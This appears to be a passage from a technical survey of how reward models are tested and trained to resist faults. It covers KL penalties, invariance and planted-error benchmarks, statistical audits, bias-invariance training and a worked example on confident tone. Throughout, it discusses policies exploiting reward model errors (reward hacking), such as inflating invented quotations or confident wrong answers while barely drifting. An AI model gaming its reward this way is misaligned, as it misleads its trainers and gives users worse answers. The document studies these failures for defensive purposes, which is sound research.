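Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty is enough. If true quality has no maximum, the reward model's errors are independent of it, and extreme errors are rare enough, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and be no better than the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally writes a response with an enormous score.

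Kwa and colleagues found mildly encouraging evidence in two open reward models, whose scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched one of the models for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence by more than 13 nats. Its average score would rise by only about 0.02, so the KL penalty would easily prevent this. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so the favourable theorem may not apply.

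In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

A policy may get worse even when its reported KL divergence is very small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. The logged KL divergence never exceeded 0.01. The sample is small. Also, training software often logs KL divergence as an average per token. If it did so here, 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer.

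The basic difficulty is that KL divergence measures how much more often the policy writes something, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Raising the share of responses with invented quotations from one in 10,000 to one in ten, without changing anything else, costs only

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.0001} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.9999} \approx 0.6 \text{ nats}$$

A policy can amplify a common fault by moving even less. If a fifth of the starting policy's responses contain needless lists, a policy that adds them to every response has moved by $\log 5$, or 1.6 nats, which is less than the 1.8 nats the formula gives for best-of-16.

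## Edit-based tests that still work, and what each can show

A policy can amplify a reward model's faults while staying close to its starting point, so developers have good reason to look for those faults before training. Edits are still among the easiest ways to find them, as long as the tester can justify the result they expect. In *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models that act as judges, every edit comes with a statement of which texts it suits, how the verdict should change and what someone must check beforehand. The least demanding expectation is that an edit leaves a ranking unchanged.

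### Rankings that should survive an edit

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is an invariance test for reward models. It edits pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some edits follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, paraphrases and lookalike letters from another alphabet. The rest are specific to certain tasks, such as renaming the variables in a program.

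Wu and colleagues tested rankings instead of scores because few edits leave quality exactly as it was. A response inside twenty quotation marks looks worse, so a slightly lower score would be reasonable. But if both responses get the same quotation marks, the order of their scores should not change:

$$\mathbb{1}[r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l)] = \mathbb{1}[r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w) > r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_l)]$$

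The tildes mark edited texts. The published results give the drop in accuracy, which is a less strict measure than this formula because new mistakes and new corrections cancel out. A model that is 90% accurate before and after an edit could have changed its preference on up to 20% of the pairs.

Across ten leading reward models, quotation marks changed accuracy by at most four points. Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points. The look-alike letters, which a reader can't tell from the originals, lowered most models' accuracy to between 51% and 63%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead on 18 of the 28 edits.

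In all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. That was the largest drop, while another model's accuracy rose from 94% to 95%. So some reward models had partly learned to recognise the box, but this isn't true of reward models in general.

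Like the format swap, a few other edits treat the two responses differently. One adds the comment "# bad" to the end of every line of the correct program and "# good" to the end of every line of the wrong one. All ten models lost between 35 and 86 points. When both programs got "# bad", eight of the ten changed by seven points or less. The uneven version can't be justified by arguing that the edit affects both responses equally. It is a fair test only because working code with a silly comment is clearly better than broken code.

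If a ranking changes, the reward model's preference depends on something that shouldn't decide it. An unchanged ranking shows very little, because a model that always prefers the longer response would pass the quotation-mark test perfectly. For this reason, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) runs label-flipping edits alongside its tests of formatting and paraphrase. An invariance test needs no boundary and no new judgement of quality, but it still assumes that the edit doesn't favour either response. It also covers only the edits on its list. Wu and colleagues wrote their edits without reference to any particular model, and they expect that edits aimed at one model would have a larger effect.

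They also trained a reward model to resist such edits. For each training response $y$ with a human rating $s$, they generated a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ and minimised

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. These are the accuracies for two kinds of prompt, in percent:

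| Prompts | Training | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 |
| | regularised | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| Safety | standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 |
| | regularised | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 |

On chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on edited pairs and 3.1 from the regularised model's lower starting accuracy. On safety, the drop shrank even though the regularised model did worse on both sets. Reporting only the drop could therefore make a weaker model look more robust.

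The regularised model was also more useful for choosing responses. Wu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses, and in some runs they trained a policy on the picks. A language model judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons, and still preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons between responses of nearly equal length.

### Errors that someone can check

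Some edits make a response worse regardless of taste, so its score should fall. RM-Bench (2024) applied this idea by setting injected errors against polished style, and *RightDiff* (2026) still uses it to check whether reward models score substance above presentation. LLMBar, an older set of pairs in which only one response follows the instruction, is also still in use, for example in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026).

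Newer tests control more carefully for what else an edit changes. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement into one copy of each answer and a similar true statement at the same place in another copy. An extra sentence interrupts both copies, so they differ mainly in whether that sentence is true. A second set used harmful and harmless statements. There was one insertion point per 1,000 tokens, so each request had 36 across the eight lengths, and the two sets together contain 7,200 pairs.

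GPT-4o, acting as the judge, missed more of the planted errors as answers grew longer, especially errors in the middle. A reward model with 8 billion parameters was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error came near the end. A tester who always put the error in the last paragraph would have overestimated this reward model's reliability.

Labels are even more certain for formal proofs and mathematics problems. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) plants errors in proofs written in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Some of the flawed proofs include comments defending the wrong step, which can expose a reward model that relies on the comments. For *EST-PRM* (2026), a language model inserted an error in the middle of correct solutions to mathematics problems. People reviewed 200 of the altered solutions and found that 98% kept the original style and that every one they accepted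 as valid reached a wrong answer because of the error.

Other edits are likely, but not certain, to make a response worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads a response by repeating its own sentences, which makes it longer and worse, so a judge that prefers the padded version is rewarding length. *BabelJudge* also deletes the last sentences of a response, which could improve a rambling one. Even a factual error may be harmless. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) instructs annotators to judge whether each corrupted response would mislead someone who hadn't seen the original. They can answer "borderline", so a tester can set aside the doubtful items.

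A reward model that scores the false version higher has made a mistake. A correct ranking shows that the model detected an error planted in this way. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble catching errors that language models made unprompted than errors they made on request. But scores on the different versions of the test correlated at more than 0.85, so planted errors may still rank reward models roughly correctly while inflating all their scores. The tester no longer needs a boundary, but must still assume that planted errors resemble the ones a policy will make.

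An edit can still produce a real label flip if it changes the criterion instead of the response. If a criterion requires a reply to recommend seeing a doctor, a reply that meets it must fail the opposite criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. A fairly small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from badly written criteria.

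An ordinary reward model doesn't take criteria as a separate input, but a tester can put them in the prompt. The shorter of two otherwise sound responses should score higher when the user asks for under 50 words, and the longer one should score higher when the user asks for at least 200. Both responses in each comparison answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in their scores cancels out.

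### Losses of confidence across many pairs

A preference can weaken considerably without flipping. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure this by comparing the Bradley-Terry probability of the better response before and after an edit. For pair $i$,

$$M_i = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta M_i = M_i - M'_i$$

where $M'_i$ is the same probability for the edited pair. If the gap between two scores falls from 2 to 1, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The preference survives, but $\Delta M_i$ records a loss of 0.15.

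Let $\overline{\Delta M}$ be the average loss over $N$ pairs and $s$ its standard deviation. The test uses two quantities:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{s}, \qquad \hat{t} = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{s/\sqrt{N}} = \hat{e}\sqrt{N}$$

The effect size $\hat{e}$ measures the average loss relative to how much the loss varies between pairs. The statistic $\hat{t}$ also grows with the number of pairs, so a trivial loss can become statistically significant. With 10,000 pairs, an effect size of 0.02 gives $\hat{t} = 2$. Zang and colleagues therefore reject a reward model only if the loss is significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the tester has chosen.

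To test significance, they ask how often chance alone would produce such a large $\hat{t}$. If an edit had no systematic effect, a loss of 0.15 would be as likely as a gain of 0.15. A program gives every difference a random sign, recalculates $\hat{t}$ and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the random results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{c + 1}{B + 1}$$

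With 999 repetitions and four such results, $\hat{p}$ is 0.005. The method assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely when there is no effect, which is a stronger assumption than that the average change is zero.

Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit, which made 260 tests on chat prompts alone. At the usual 5% threshold, about 13 tests would look significant even if no edit had any effect. The team therefore used a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures.

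More than 20 of the models lost confidence significantly on chat prompts under at least one kind of edit. Translating the responses or replacing words in them with synonyms caused the most widespread losses, while noise in the prompts, such as a stray web link, had less effect. The losses were smaller for mathematics and code than for chat and safety.

The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of pairs, but not for a bad edit. If translation damages the better response more than the worse one, the reward model should become less confident, but the test will still show a significant loss. The test also detects only losses. When Zang and colleagues converted responses to Markdown, one model became more confident, with an effect size of −0.49. The test doesn't count this as a problem, although the formatting should have made no difference.

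Probabilities also barely move when one response is far ahead, so a model with widely spaced scores can seem steadier than it is.

To test whether the audit predicts anything about policies, Zang and colleagues chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. They trained two policies on each, one under ordinary conditions and one with edited prompts and restyled responses, and had GPT-5 compare the two. The second policy won less often when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation −0.881). This is encouraging, but choosing models from both extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and the training prompts came from the same chat set as the audit. The comparison measures how much these particular edits harm a policy, so a reward model could do well on it and still produce poor policies.

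### Edits as training data

A developer can also add edited responses to a reward model's training data. Occasional wrong labels do less harm there than in a test, but labels that are wrong in a consistent way teach the model a new fault, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found when they trained models to dislike structure. The main difficulty is getting many labels that are nearly always right.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a method called CROME that adds two kinds of pairs:

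- For a causal pair, a language model lists qualities that should matter for the question, such as accuracy, and rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of them. The better version gets the preference.
- For a neutral pair, the program attaches two existing responses to an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

Suppose a clear and a muddled explanation of how to bake bread both appear under a question about tax. Neither helps, so the clear one's neat headings no longer come with a more useful answer. For such pairs, with $d$ as the difference between the two scores, the training loss is

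$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$. The tie label is cheap because irrelevance makes both responses useless, and nobody has to specify in advance which superficial features to suppress. It isn't always correct, since an insult is a worse reply to a question about tax than a bread recipe is. The researchers also tried paraphrases as ties, but warn that paraphrasing can change the content too.

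With a 9-billion-parameter base model and Bradley-Terry training, CROME reached 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for an earlier method of adding data and 79.1% for ordinary training. CROME scored almost 11 points higher than the earlier method on safety but about three points lower on difficult chat prompts. Another version of CROME did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 edits in the researchers' own reconstruction of the test by Wu and colleagues, so the improvement carried over to edits it had not trained on.

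Srivastava and colleagues also compared CROME with an ordinary reward model in best-of-$n$ sampling, with GPT-4 as judge. At $n = 4$, CROME's choice won 28% of comparisons, the ordinary model's won 14%, and the rest were ties. At $n = 32$, the figures were 45% and 22%. CROME won 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties at both sizes, so its overall lead grew because ties became rarer.

Sometimes a detail should change the answer to one question but not to another. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person they mention. A language model then labelled every pair under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

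| Label | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the answer should stay the same | 1,737 | cooking instructions for a Black or white user |
| Dependent: the answer should change | 379 | notable female or male film-makers |
| Agnostic: either is acceptable | 466 | advice before a blind date |

Before any training, they had a reward model score identical responses under both prompts of each invariant pair. Scores were 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and also when it mentioned a man instead of a woman. These average differences may reflect only the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in every prompt's scores. They also have no effect on the reinforcement learning used in the paper, which compares responses only with others to the same prompt.

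The difference also depended on which prompt a response was written for, which is more useful evidence. Responses written for the white version gained 0.331 points under the white prompt, while those written for the Black version gained only 0.153. Half the gap between these gains, about 0.09, is a bonus for responses written for the race in the prompt. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. Training can exploit such a bonus because it changes how responses to the same prompt rank against one another.

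To counter it, Demir and colleagues compare both groups' responses under one prompt. A fixed set of rules, $\tau$, swaps words such as "he" and "she". If $y$ is a response to the female prompt $x$ and $y'$ a response to the male prompt $x'$, the gap under the female prompt is

$$\delta_x = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, \tau(y'))\big]$$

Both terms contain the same constant, which cancels. Training penalises the square of this gap and of the matching gap under $x'$, but only for pairs with the invariant label.

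Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the policy's reward and lowered its scores on all four measures of equal treatment. The penalty kept those scores higher at a similar reward, but it only slowed the growth of bias. When the training also included dependent pairs, the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions ended as large as it did without the penalty. Language models judged the open-ended responses, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair. The researchers acknowledge that the labels involve contestable views about when race or gender should matter.

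### A worked test of confident tone

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model prefers a confident tone. An edit can make a response more confident in at least two ways. Changing "a 60% chance of rain" to "a 95% chance" changes the forecast, while changing "I think the bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge opened in 1932" mostly changes the tone. The developer chooses the second, narrower kind of edit and tells a language model to remove phrases such as "I think" and leave every fact, number and caveat in place.

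Even "I think" can affect the quality of an answer, because a wrong answer does more harm when it sounds certain. The tester therefore edits 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers to factual questions. Scores rise by an average of 0.6 for the correct answers and 0.5 for the incorrect ones. So far, the tester can conclude only that this rewriter's edits raise this reward model's scores on these answers.

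Next, the same rewriter paraphrases each original, changing about as many words but keeping the hedges. The paraphrases score 0.2 higher than the originals in both groups, which leaves 0.4 and 0.3 for the confident wording. In a related check, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite every response in the benchmark and tests whether reward models keep their preferences. The tester can also have a model rewrite the confident and hedged versions. If the score difference persists, confident wording raises the score by more than rewording alone does, though this doesn't settle whether it should.

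For that, the tester needs human raters. They see the confident version and the paraphrase in random order, along with the correct answer, because many of them would otherwise reward a confident mistake. The raters first check that both versions make the same factual claims and that one sounds more confident, and the tester drops the pairs where the edit failed. Then the raters choose the better version. Suppose 60% prefer the confident version of a correct answer, but only 20% prefer the confident version of an incorrect one. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these preference rates into the expected effects in the table.

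| Original answer | Change after confident edit | Change after paraphrase | Effect of confident wording | Effect expected from votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.41 |
| Incorrect | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −1.39 |

The reward model agrees with the raters almost exactly on correct answers, but it raises the scores of incorrect answers that are stated confidently, when it should lower them. The developer's suspicion was therefore too broad. An average over all 400 answers would have hidden this problem.

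If the effect on incorrect answers has a standard deviation of 1.0, the effect size is 0.3 and $\hat{t}$ is about 4.2, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can then extend the conclusion to similar questions and edits. The size of the error, but not its direction, depends on the reward model's scores being on the Bradley-Terry scale.

The last step is to train a policy on the reward model and sample its answers to the same new questions before and after training. The tester checks the answers against an answer key, and people judge which ones sound confident, so the measurement doesn't depend on the reward model. Suppose confident wrong answers rise from 8% of responses to 14%. Something other than the reward model's fault might have made the policy sound surer during training, so the tester trains a second policy from the same starting point, using a reward model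 with the fault corrected. If the second policy reaches only 9%, the fault probably caused most of the increase, though the correction may have changed other things about the reward model.

The tester should also repeat the edits on the trained policy's own answers, because the reward model may react differently to them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does something similar for computer code, measuring a judge's accuracy throughout training on the changing output of the policy that learns from it. If confident mistakes don't become more common, the reward model still has the fault, but the policy didn't exploit it in this training run. It still could in a longer run or with a weaker penalty on drift.
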